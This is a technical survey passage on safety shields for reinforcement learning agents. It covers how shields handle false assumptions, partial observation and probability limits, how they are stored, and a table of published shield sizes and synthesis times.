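Georgescu and colleagues' main contribution is a method for handling assumptions that turn out to be false. When a monitor detects that the environment has violated an assumption, a learning program weakens the assumptions to fit the observed behaviour. A synthesis tool then checks whether the system can still meet its guarantees. If it can't, the learning program weakens the guarantees too, and the tool computes a new shield.

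One example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and must be off when there is methane, which could explode. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together, but in the test environment they do. The repaired specification requires pumping at high water only when there is no methane.

With the repaired shield, the agent obeyed these rules in every test episode and had an average reward of −765. A fixed controller synthesised from the repaired specification also obeyed them every time but averaged −1,018, so leaving the agent free to choose among the allowed actions improved the reward substantially. An agent without a shield reached −672 but broke the rules in every episode.

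In another test, based on the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine's oxygen began to run out twice as fast as the specification assumed. The original shield let the oxygen run out in every test episode, while the repaired shield always prevented this. The agent's average reward was still only 59, compared with 225 in training. The success rates in both tests measure only compliance with safety rules, so they don't show whether the agents achieved liveness goals.

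Georgescu and colleagues also consider a liveness goal for the mine, that high water always eventually clears. No controller can guarantee this if methane may stay forever, so they assume that the mine is infinitely often free of methane for two steps in a row. A monitor can never prove this assumption false, because the methane might still clear later. It can only warn the engineers when the methane has stayed unusually long.

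## Shields with partial observation or probability limits

The shields described so far can determine the game's current position, and they enforce their specifications on every run or with probability one. Under these two conditions, a shield needs only one memory state to enforce an invariant. It can need far more if it can't observe the environment's state or if the specification only limits the probability of harm.

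### A corridor of identical cells

A corridor has four cells, numbered 1 to 4, and a staircase at each end. A robot starts in cell 1 and has to move one cell left or right at every step. The requirement that it must never fall down the stairs is an invariant.

A shield that can observe the robot's cell needs no memory. It blocks "left" in cell 1 and "right" in cell 4. If all four cells look the same to the sensors, a shield with one memory state responds the same way each time the agent proposes "right". An agent that always proposes "right" would then keep moving in one direction until it fell. Two memory states are enough for safety, because the shield can make the robot alternate between right and left. A maximally permissive shield needs four, one for each cell.

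In this corridor, the shield can compute the robot's exact cell from the moves so far. When moves are uncertain, it has to store the set of cells the robot could be in. In a second version of the corridor, a wall replaces the left staircase, so moving left from cell 1 has no effect. The floor is also slippery, so "right" moves the robot one or two cells, while "left" still moves it exactly one.

| Cells the robot may be in | Shield allows | After "left" | After "right" |
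|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | left, right | {1} | {2, 3} |
| {1, 2} | left, right | {1} | {2, 3, 4} |
| {2, 3} | left | {1, 2} | may fall |
| {1, 2, 3} | left | {1, 2} | may fall |
| {2, 3, 4} | left | {1, 2, 3} | may fall |

The first column shows the belief support, which is the set of environment states that are possible given what the shield has observed. Four cells have 15 non-empty subsets, but only five occur here. Of these, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3} can merge because only the rightmost possible cell matters. A maximally permissive shield therefore needs four memory states, while a shield that always sends the robot left needs one.

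A set of n states has 2^n − 1 non-empty subsets, and a shield may need a memory state for each. Suppose one of n rooms contains a bomb, and a robot waiting in a hall must never enter the room with the bomb. At each step, a sensor rules out one room. The belief support is the set of rooms not yet ruled out. A maximally permissive shield has to let the robot enter exactly the rooms that have been ruled out, so each support requires a different list of allowed actions. For 20 rooms, the shield needs 1,048,575 memory states, although 20 bits can store any of the sets. If the shield could observe where the bomb is, it would need only one memory state.

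### Shields that track belief supports

The standard model for such problems is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation that may not identify the state. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, combined belief-support shields with deep reinforcement learning. After an action a and an observation z, the support B becomes

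B′ = { s′ : a can lead from some state in B to s′, and s′ can produce z }

This update requires no probabilities, only a list of the possible transitions and observations.

The agent has to avoid certain bad states and reach a goal with probability one. Carr and colleagues use an earlier result by Junges, Jansen and Seshia that whether this is possible depends only on the support. The shield can therefore treat supports as the positions of a game and, like a shield with full observation, allow the actions that are sure to keep the agent in the winning region. A set of winning states may still be a losing support. In the corridor with two staircases, {1} and {4} are winning but {1, 4} is losing, because either move might make the robot fall.

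Deciding whether a support is winning takes exponential time in the worst case. Carr and colleagues compute their shields with a method based on a SAT solver, and tested them in six grid worlds:

| Environment | Task | Model states | Seconds to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Cross a maze of traps from an unknown starting cell | 37 | 2 |
| Refuel | Cross a grid without running out of fuel | 270 | 6 |
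| Rocks | Collect a valuable rock and avoid dangerous ones | 331 | 19 |
| Evade | Reach a door while escaping a faster robot | 4,232 | 142 |
| Intercept | Catch a robot before it leaves | 4,705 | 116 |
| Avoid | Reach a corner while keeping away from patrols | 5,976 | 167 |

Obstacle has only 37 states, but they form about 137 billion non-empty subsets, so the method is practical only because it can ignore most of them. Carr and colleagues report model sizes and computation times, but not how many supports each shield covers.

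The main experiments used REINFORCE, a basic deep learning algorithm for policies. Averaged over the six environments, the agent broke the safety rule in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes without a shield and in none with one. When the shield was removed after 1,000 episodes, switching it off suddenly led to 1,867 violations during training, while fading it out led to 27.

Shielded agents usually learned faster as well. In Obstacle, a random policy crashed after about 12 steps without the shield but reached the goal after about 47 steps with it. In Evade, the shield made little difference to the reward, because the actions it blocked rarely led to a collision. Giving the agent the belief support as an extra input also helped, but less than the shield did, and it didn't prevent violations.

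As with any safety shield, the agent is guaranteed to avoid bad states only if the model includes every transition that the real environment allows. Guaranteeing that the agent reaches the goal also requires that the model have no other transitions and that the agent keep trying every allowed action. Even then, the shield sets no limit on how long the agent may take.

### Larger models and less reliable sensors

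*Compositional shield synthesis* by Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu splits the environment into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a shield for each. At run time, each shield tracks the set of possible states in its part, called the support, and the agent may take only actions that all the shields allow. Splitting 400 cells into four parts of 100 reduces the number of possible supports from about 2^400 to 2^100 per part. The four supports together hold as much information as a single support for the whole grid, but synthesis no longer requires solving a game over their combinations.

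In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, the largest model listed for the compositional method has 49,235 states, about five times the 10,368 states of the largest model that the single-shield method solved. The paper reports a larger improvement, of two orders of magnitude, in the size of environments it can handle. The true factor may be higher than five, because the compositional method also handled a larger Evade grid whose full model was too big to build. Agents with compositional shields never broke the safety rule, and after training they succeeded in 95% of runs, the same as with a single shield.

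The safety proof shows that the combined shield never allows a step into a bad state, but not that the separate lists always have an action in common. Suppose a lift leaves the robot in cell 1 or cell 4 of the corridor with two staircases, and each half of the corridor has its own shield. Neither shield forbids the lift, since each can handle the cell in its own half. But afterwards one shield allows only "right" and the other only "left", so the robot has no allowed action. A single shield for the whole corridor would have forbidden the lift.

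In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) tested the support-based shield with sensors that sometimes misread the state. The shield treats a state with probability 0.49 the same as one with probability 0.0001, so frequent misreadings can make every action look dangerous. In TaxiNet, an aircraft taxiing task with only 16 states, no support was winning. In their version of Obstacle, 98–99% of runs got stuck because the shield blocked every action. In a version of Refuel with 344 states and more hidden information, there were too many reachable supports to compute a shield. Carr and colleagues computed a shield for 5,976 states in under three minutes, so the number of states alone is a poor guide to the difficulty.

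Scarbro and Mangal's alternative stores a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state, or two real numbers per state. It allows an action only if a fully observing shield would also allow it with probability at least β, under every set of state probabilities within the bounds. In TaxiNet, at the setting with the fewest failures, 25.5% of runs failed and 21.5% got stuck. If the sensor estimates are correct, the formal guarantee in their experiments is a chance of at least β^H of staying safe for H steps, which is only 36% for 20 steps with β = 0.95. Updating the bounds is also slow, and was impractical for models with 82 and 344 states.

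### Comparing risks one state at a time

Memory can also come from the specification's tolerance for harm. In many environments no policy is completely safe, or the only safe ones achieve nothing. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore allow some risk. For each state s and action a, they compute r(s, a), the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes a and then always makes the safest choice. If r*(s) is the smallest of these risks in state s, the shield allows a when

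δ · r(s, a) ≤ r*(s)

With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, with δ = 0.5 it allows those with up to twice the smallest risk, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. It looks up the risks for the current state, so it needs no memory of the past.

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the shield compared risks over the next ten steps. In a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it won no games with or without the shield. The shield improved its score, but looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding it. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

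The shield does not limit the risk over a whole run. Suppose a robot has to cross three roads. At each of the first two, it can use a safe bridge or walk across, with a 10% risk of an accident. The third road has no bridge, so the smallest possible total risk is 10%. Walking across one of the first two roads raises the total risk to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. This is less than twice the minimum, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows it at both roads. A robot that walks across all three has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. With 20 optional bridges instead of two, the shield would still allow the robot to walk across every road, for a total risk of about 89%.

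Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can lead to a high probability of harm. They mention a stricter shield that assumes every later choice will be the worst one possible, but it may leave the agent with no allowed action.

### Remembering how much risk the agent has taken

If the specification limits the robot's total risk to 20%, the robot may cross one of the first two roads but not both. To let the robot choose which one, the shield has to remember at the second road whether the robot crossed the first. The rule is still an invariant and the shield can observe the robot's position, so only the probability limit makes this memory necessary. Heck and colleagues use an example with the same numbers to show that shields for such limits depend on history.

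Their proof that no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive uses a different example. A robot ends up on the left or the right with equal probability. On each side it can choose a safe action or one that certainly causes harm, and the total risk must not exceed 50%. The robot may therefore choose the harmful action on one side but not on both. When it proposes this action on the left, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done on the right. Blocking the action may interfere with a policy that respects the limit, but allowing it on both sides lets the total risk reach 100%.

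Heck and colleagues therefore build safe shields that add allowed choices one at a time, checking the total risk after each addition. In a drone delivery model with a 20% limit, a shield that used the full history allowed 66% of a reward-seeking agent's choices, while a memoryless one allowed 24%. In a power management model, the memoryless shield allowed slightly more choices than the full-history shield and used 26.5 megabytes of working memory, compared with 391.

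*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds a "safety level" to each state, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the highest acceptable probability of harm from that point on. With each action, the agent also chooses a level for every possible next state. The average of these levels, weighted by the probability of each next state, must not exceed the current level. No level may be lower than the smallest risk achievable from its state.

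At the first road, the robot starts with a level of 0.2. If it walks across, it has an accident with probability 0.1, and an accident counts as level 1. Its level q after a safe crossing must therefore satisfy

0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · q ≤ 0.2

so q is at most about 0.111. Walking across the second road would require a level of 0.19, so the robot has to use the bridge (or walk with a probability of at most about 12%). If it uses the first bridge, it can keep its level of 0.2 and walk across the second road.

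This method also avoids the problem in Heck and colleagues' proof, because the agent announces its plan for both sides in advance. It can assign level 1 to either side and level 0 to the other. But the learner has to observe the safety level and choose new levels as part of every action.

Because the level can be any real number in an interval, the augmented process has infinitely many states. A designer could make it finite by rounding each new level down to the nearest hundredth, except where the rounded level would be below the smallest achievable risk. Rounding down never increases the risk, but it can block some acceptable behaviour.

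The method requires known transition probabilities for the part of the environment that affects safety. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related shield that needs only the possible transitions in advance and updates its estimates of their probabilities during training. *ProSh* (2025) also adds a risk value to the state but does not use a model of the environment. Its safety guarantee depends on how accurately a trained neural network estimates risk.

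### Probability limits inside other probability limits

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2* (2026), extend state augmentation to a logic in which one probability limit can contain another. In this logic, P≥q(φ) means that φ holds with probability at least q. Their experiments use the formula

P≥q(G P≥0.6(G ¬unsafe))

The inner part, P≥0.6(G ¬unsafe), holds in a situation if the agent will avoid unsafe states forever from there with probability at least 0.6. The whole formula requires the agent to always remain in such situations with probability at least q. A designer could use the inner limit to define when a human should take over, and q to limit how often that happens.

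The augmentation stores two kinds of information:

- one bit for each subformula that is true or false in a state, such as "the current state is not unsafe";
- one real number between 0 and 1 for each subformula about a whole run, which sets the probability with which it must hold from now on.

The formula above has two subformulas about runs, one for each G, so the augmentation stores two real numbers and a few bits that are determined by those numbers and the current state. The amount stored depends on the formula, not on the size of the environment. But the numbers can take infinitely many values, so this augmentation isn't finite either, and the resulting controller isn't strictly a finite-state shield.

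At each step, the agent proposes a probability for each action and new numbers for every possible next state. The shield checks that the weighted average of the new numbers is at least the current number. The inequality is reversed because these are probabilities of success instead of harm. If the inner number falls below 0.6, the inner condition fails and the outer number becomes 0. With q = 0.5 but not q = 0.9, an agent facing two equally likely branches could therefore let the inner condition fail on one of them, as long as it satisfied the condition forever on the other.

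The new numbers must also belong to a set of achievable combinations, which the algorithm computes in advance for each state, so the agent always has an acceptable proposal available. If the agent's proposal is unacceptable, the program mixes it with one known to be safe until the result passes the check. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the agent satisfies the formula throughout training, and that an optimal policy in the augmented process earns as much reward as any safe policy can.

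They tested the method with q = 0.5 and q = 0.9 on a media-streaming task, a 15 × 15 grid with bombs, and two versions of Pac-Man with one ghost. The larger Pac-Man model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins, which don't affect safety. The results are reward curves averaged over three to five training runs, which show that learning with such a formula is feasible at this size. The experiments don't compare the method with any other or count violations, so the evidence for safety is the proof.

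## How shields are stored, and the sizes that have been measured

The engineer's computer has to hold the whole game in memory while synthesizing a shield, but at run time the agent's computer needs to hold only the finished shield and its current state. These two amounts of memory can differ enormously, and few papers report either in bytes.

### Memory during synthesis

The hardware shields of Bloem and colleagues need a much larger game than their rules suggest. After a mistake, the shield may change the design's outputs for at most k steps. It can't tell which of the allowed outputs the design was meant to produce, so it tracks every automaton state the design could now be in. An automaton with r states has 2^r sets of states. With a counter up to k and some bookkeeping, the game has at most

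4 · r · ((k + 1) · 2^r + 1)

positions. For the traffic lights, r is 4 (including the error state) and k is 1, which gives 528 positions, although the finished shield needs only three states. For the rule with a 256-step limit, the bound exceeds 10⁸⁰, yet synthesis took 33 seconds, because most of these sets never occur.

The number of automaton states is a poor guide to how long the tool takes. Bloem and colleagues also tested rules for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which device may use a shared connection. The tool took 0.1 seconds on one combination of rules with 12 automaton states, but failed to finish within an hour on another that also had 12. Part of the reason is probably that the quick combination involved three output signals and the slow one seven, which raises the number of possible outputs per step from 8 to 128.

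Shields for learning agents do not use sets of states, because after replacing an action they continue from the position that the replacement leads to.

Published figures for peak memory during synthesis are hard to find. Bloem and colleagues used a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, and Alshiekh and colleagues used one with 16, but neither group reports how much of that memory synthesis used.

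### What a table costs

The simplest way to store a finished shield is a table with one row per state and one bit per action, where 1 means "allowed". The largest kitchen game for which Anand and colleagues computed a STARs template had 2.2 million states. For a game of that size with six actions, the table would need

2,200,000 · 6 = 13,200,000 bits

or about 1.65 megabytes. That is negligible on a laptop but too much for many small microcontrollers.

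This figure assumes that the shield can read its state from its observations. If it has to track the state itself, it must also store the transitions. A state number takes 22 bits, so with one successor for each state and action, the transitions take about 290 million bits, or 36 megabytes. If ten labels can follow each action, the transitions take ten times as much. During the run, only the 22-bit number of the current state changes. The theory's memory states correspond to the values of that number, and the rest of the storage is a fixed program.

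Real files can be much larger than these minimums. Avni and colleagues' traffic shield takes roughly 23 bytes per entry, although one bit is enough to choose between two commands. A probabilistic shield may store the risk of each action instead of a single bit, so the designer can change the threshold later. If each risk is a 32-bit number, the table for 2.2 million states would take 52.8 megabytes.

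### Binary decision diagrams and circuits

A table stores every entry separately, even when the entries follow a pattern. A binary decision diagram (BDD) can save space by using such patterns. It represents a yes-or-no function of several bits as a graph in which each node tests one bit and has one outgoing edge for 0 and one for 1. Every path tests the bits in the same order, and the diagram stores identical parts only once. To look up an action, the shield writes its state in binary and follows a single path, which takes at most 22 tests for 2.2 million states.

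The a diagram's size can depend heavily on the order in which it reads the bits. Suppose two robots move among 1,024 cells and must never be in the same cell. Each position takes ten bits. If the diagram compares the positions bit by bit, it needs 30 nodes. If it reads the whole first position before the second, it needs at least 1,024 nodes, because it has to distinguish all possible first positions. This follows from the residual argument, with the bits of a state in place of the steps of a run.

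Bloem and colleagues used BDDs to solve their games and then turned the strategies into circuits. One of the bus arbiter's rules forbids starting a new transfer before a locked transfer of four units has ended. The rule's automaton has six states, including the error state. The shield initially had 8 latches and 142 multiplexers (switches that select one of two inputs), and a circuit optimiser reduced it to 4 latches and 77 gates.

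Without the rule that both roads must be red before the green light switches from one to the other, the traffic-light shield has no latches and only three gates. The remaining rules are invariants, so the shield needs no memory.

Shield circuits for rules with deadlines grow at very different rates as the deadline gets longer. One tested rule requires that if a certain event ever happens, a second event follows. With a limit of 4 steps, its automaton has 7 states and its shield has 79 gates. With a limit of 256 steps, the automaton has 259 states and the shield has 890 gates, so the circuit grows much more slowly than the automaton. Another rule requires a response before an interrupting event. Raising its limit from 12 steps to 16 adds only four automaton states, but the shield grows from 2,901 gates to 13,140 and the synthesis time rises from 5.4 seconds to 377.

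### Decision trees for continuous spaces

Physical quantities such as speed and height vary continuously, so a shield for them must divide up the space of possible values. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that divides this space into a grid of rectangular cells and solves a safety game on them. The tool simulates each action from several points in each cell to find out where it can lead. These simulations may miss a rare outcome, so they provide statistical evidence that the shield is safe rather than a proof.

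The main example is a bouncing ball that loses speed at every bounce and must never come to rest. Ten times a second, a player decides whether to hit it, and a hit works only if the ball is at least four metres up. The grid has 1,300 steps of velocity, 550 steps of height and two modes (moving or stopped), which makes 1,430,000 cells. When an agent was trained with this shield to use few hits, none of its 10,000 two-minute test runs was unsafe. At 99% confidence, the chance of failure in such a run is below about 0.05%.

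Neighbouring cells usually allow the same actions, so Brorholt and colleagues merge them into larger rectangles. Their algorithm takes a cell and extends it in one direction at a time. Each extension has to meet three conditions:

- All cells in the new rectangle allow the same actions.
- The rectangle doesn't overlap one that is already finished.
- It doesn't cut any remaining region into two.

The result is a decision tree in which each inner node compares one variable with a threshold, such as "is the velocity below 3?", and each leaf contains a list of allowed actions. The algorithm doesn't always find the smallest tree, but it keeps every list unchanged, so the shield stays as permissive as before.

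For the ball, 1,430,000 cells became 2,972 regions, a reduction by a factor of 481. The saving in bytes is smaller, a factor of about 20. A table with two actions per cell takes about 358 kilobytes. Each region takes about 46 bits for its boundaries and allowed actions, or about 17 kilobytes for all the regions, plus some space for the tree's branches. This saving could determine whether the shield fits on an embedded device.

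None of this changes the number of memory states. The ball's shield depends only on the current cell, so it has one memory state before and after the reduction.

### Several small machines in parallel

Splitting a machine into smaller ones can help when it has too many memory states. In the letter game of Dziembowski and colleagues, n small machines, one for each place in the list, can replace a single machine that has n! states. In one scheme, when the environment names a letter, the machine holding it outputs its place, which is the controller's answer, and becomes empty. Each letter ahead of it then moves back one place, and the named letter goes to the first machine. With ten letters, a single machine needs 3,628,800 states, while the split version needs ten machines of about eleven states each (one for each letter and one for "empty"), plus a small machine to coordinate them.

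Moving the letters takes up to ten internal steps, so saving space adds some delay. In general, the delay can be much longer. Dziembowski and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that builds such a set of machines for any game, provided that the winning condition also comes as a set of small machines. The algorithm can be this fast, even though finding out who wins such games can be very hard, because the machines work out the strategy while they play it. They may therefore take an enormous number of internal steps before each move, which would make the shield too slow for a robot that has to act ten times a second.

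### Computing safety during the run

Online shielding makes the same trade in practice. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) observe that many agents don't have to decide at every step. A service robot driving down a corridor, for example, has no choice to make until it reaches the end, so the shield can use that time to analyse the choices the robot will have there.

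The computation starts as soon as the robot leaves a decision point. The other robots' positions when it reaches the next one are still unknown, so the computation covers all their possible movements. For each situation and each action, the shield builds a small MDP that covers the next k steps and computes the lowest achievable probability of an accident. When the robot arrives, the shield compares each action's risk with the smallest one, as Jansen and colleagues' shield does. It needs to store results only for situations that can arise soon.

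*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) tested online shielding on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which the shield has to stop a snake from entering a corridor where a collision is likely. If every corridor takes at least one second to cross, the shield can look 17 steps ahead.

Könighofer and colleagues list several limitations of their method. It has no guaranteed maximum computation time, so the agent must be able to wait if the analysis isn't ready. The shield can't detect dangers more than k steps away. The small MDPs can also become large when there are many other agents or many decisions within the horizon. One opponent that chooses between three corridors five times has 243 possible routes, while three such opponents have about 14 million combinations of routes. If every step requires a decision, there is almost no time to compute, so the method probably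 won't work.

An agent usually still needs its shield after training, so the shield has to be stored or computed for as long as the agent is in use. In most of the Snake experiments, policies trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than policies trained without one, probably because a shielded agent never experiences the consequences of the actions that the shield blocks.

### Shields for changing rules

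*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that is partly computed in advance and partly computed as the robot moves. The robot drives through unknown territory and sees obstacles only within a small square around it, so the set of forbidden positions changes as it moves. Even on the coarsest grid, the square has 400 cells. Each cell may or may not contain an obstacle, so a separate shield for every arrangement would require 2^400 shields.

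Corsi and colleagues instead compute 400 shields in advance, one for each cell an obstacle could occupy. At run time, the algorithm selects the shields for the obstacles in view and keeps only the actions that all of them allow. Combining shields this way can leave a state with no allowed action, as it can with the two halves of a corridor in Carr and colleagues' compositional method. The algorithm therefore computes the winning region again, which is faster than usual because the precomputed shields have already removed most of the dangerous actions.

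The robot can't see beyond the square, so the shield treats everything outside as an obstacle. Any move the shield allows therefore remains safe when the square moves with the robot and new obstacles come into view. The robot never collided in the tests but sometimes got stuck.

The offline computation took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest. Updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, and computing a new one from scratch was up to five times slower. But the robot's model assumes a new command every 0.1 seconds, so most of these updates would arrive too late for a robot that keeps moving.

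The precomputed shields would also be large if stored as tables. The coarsest grid has about 8,400 cells in the visible square, counting the robot's heading, and 85 combinations of speed and steering, so its 400 tables would need about 36 megabytes in total. The finest grid has more shields and more cells per shield, which raises the total to about 450 megabytes. Corsi and colleagues use BDDs, which are probably much smaller, but they don't report the size of the BDDs.

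### Formulas instead of a grid

A shield for a continuous space can also store most of its rules without a grid. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, store the rules as formulas over real numbers. Before deployment, a program checks that every situation has at least one safe action. At run time, a solver tests the agent's action and, if it is unsafe, finds the closest safe one.

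To keep their navigation robot from going in circles, the shield also forbids it to repeat an action in the same place within a certain number of steps. To enforce this, the shield keeps a queue of the robot's latest positions, headings and actions. Their version stores 13 entries of five numbers each, or about 260 bytes at 32 bits per number. An explicit automaton for the same queue would have an enormous number of states.

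A longer queue needs little extra space but can make the rules impossible to satisfy. Kim and colleagues divided the possible actions into 30 groups. A queue of 13 entries can block at most 13 groups, while a queue of 100 can block all 30. In 500 test episodes with the longer queue, the robot never ran out of safe actions, but the offline check found that it could. With only three groups, it ran out in 336 of the 500 episodes.

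Kim and colleagues' own comparison of shielding methods classifies theirs as not yet able to run in real time.

### Published sizes

The table collects the figures from these papers. A dash means the paper doesn't give the number. The automaton sizes include the error state, and some are worked out from the rules or diagrams in the papers. In rows from before 2025, the synthesis times reflect old computers and early tools, but the state counts are still valid.

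| Source | System | States of the specification automaton | States of the model or game | Size of the shield | Synthesis time | Run-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloem and colleagues, 2015 | Traffic lights | 4 | no model | 5 latches, 41 gates | under 1 s | – |
| | Bus arbiter, one rule | 6 | no model | 4 latches, 77 gates | under 1 s | – |
| | Second event within 256 steps | 259 | no model | 18 latches, 890 gates | 34 s | – |
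| | Response before an interruption, within 16 steps | 18 | no model | 18 latches, 13,140 gates | 377 s | – |
| Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017 | Water tank | 7 | 602 (game) | – | under 1 s | – |
| | 9 × 9 grid with bombs | 4 | – | – | 2 s | – |
| | 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | 2 | – | – | 0.6 s | – |
| | Self-driving car | – | – | – | 2 s | – |
| *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, 2020 | Snake | 2 | built during the run | nothing stored in advance | none | 1 s to look 17 steps ahead |
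| Brorholt and colleagues, 2025 | Bouncing ball | 2 | 1,430,000 cells | 2,972 regions | 218 s + 53 s to compress | – |
| | Bouncing ball, using energy | 2 | 1,300 cells | 79 regions | 5 s before compression | – |
| | Voltage converter | 2 | 136,800 cells | 571 regions | 1,430 s + 21 s | – |
| | Random walk with a deadline | 2 | 40,000 cells | 60 regions | 82 s + 1.5 s | – |
| | Water tank, different model | 2 | 168 cells | 24 regions | 0.1 s + 0.1 s | – |
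| Corsi and colleagues, 2025 | Robot among unknown obstacles | 2 | about 8,400 to 37,000 cells, from the grid spacing | – | 3 to 19 min | under 1 s to a few seconds per step |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | Robot navigating without a map | – | no grid of states | formulas and a queue of 13 entries | – | too slow for real time |

None of the stored shields has a reported lookup time, perhaps because a lookup in a table or small tree is so quick that it didn't seem worth measuring.

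### Is it the rules or the model?

In every row for a learning agent that gives both sizes, the model is larger than the specification automaton. The water tank's automaton has seven states and its abstraction has 101, both counting the error state. The bouncing ball has two automaton states and 1,430,000 cells. Bloem and colleagues' shields have no model of the environment, so the size of their games depends only on the rules and the limit on interference.

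But much of the model's size comes from the choice of grid. The two rows for the bouncing ball have the same physics and the same rule. Brorholt and colleagues replaced the ball's height with its mechanical energy, which for height p and velocity v is

e = 9.81 · p + v²/2

per kilogram. While the ball is in the air, its height and velocity change constantly but its energy stays the same, so even large cells predict its movement well. This reduced the grid from 1,430,000 cells to 1,300. Simply making the original grid coarser would not have worked as well. Each cell would then mix dangerous situations with harmless ones, and Brorholt and colleagues found that the shield blocks more actions or ceases to exist.

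Refining a grid increases its memory use much more in higher dimensions. Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 4 in two dimensions and by 256 in eight. A grid with 60 steps in each of eight dimensions has about 168 trillion cells, and storing one bit per cell takes 21 terabytes.

A designer can often leave most of the environment out of the shield. In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a car moves in a world of 480 × 480 pixels, but its shield tracks only which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall. Their Seaquest agent learns from images of the screen, while its shield needs only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers it has picked up.

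The model can also be learned from data. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) starts with a one-state model and a shield that allows everything. As the agent explores, the program arranges the observed histories in a tree, merges points whose futures look statistically similar, and computes a new shield from the merged model. The early shields offer little protection because they are built from little data. The designer still chooses which observations count as relevant to safety, and this choice helps determine how many states the model needs.

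The boundary between rules and model isn't always clear. The rule for the random walk is that it must cover a certain distance before time runs out. But Brorholt and colleagues' tool accepts only invariants, so the clock has to be part of the model. The specification automaton needs only two states because the grid records the time.

The table is also too small and selective to show that rules rarely matter. Most of the rules for learning agents are invariants, so the model was bound to be larger than the rule. But the timing rule for ten independent valves has about 60 million automaton states, far more than the bouncing ball has cells. No row combines a detailed model with that many timed rules. Researchers also tend to publish examples their tools can solve. The sizes in the table mix gates, cells and regions.

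Bloem and colleagues are unusual in reporting failures. Synthesis timed out for three of their nine combinations of arbiter rules, although the automata had only 12 to 23 states. They argue that this should rarely matter, because the critical rules of a real system are usually few and simple. Testing that for learning agents would require keeping one environment fixed and adding timed rules until synthesis fails.
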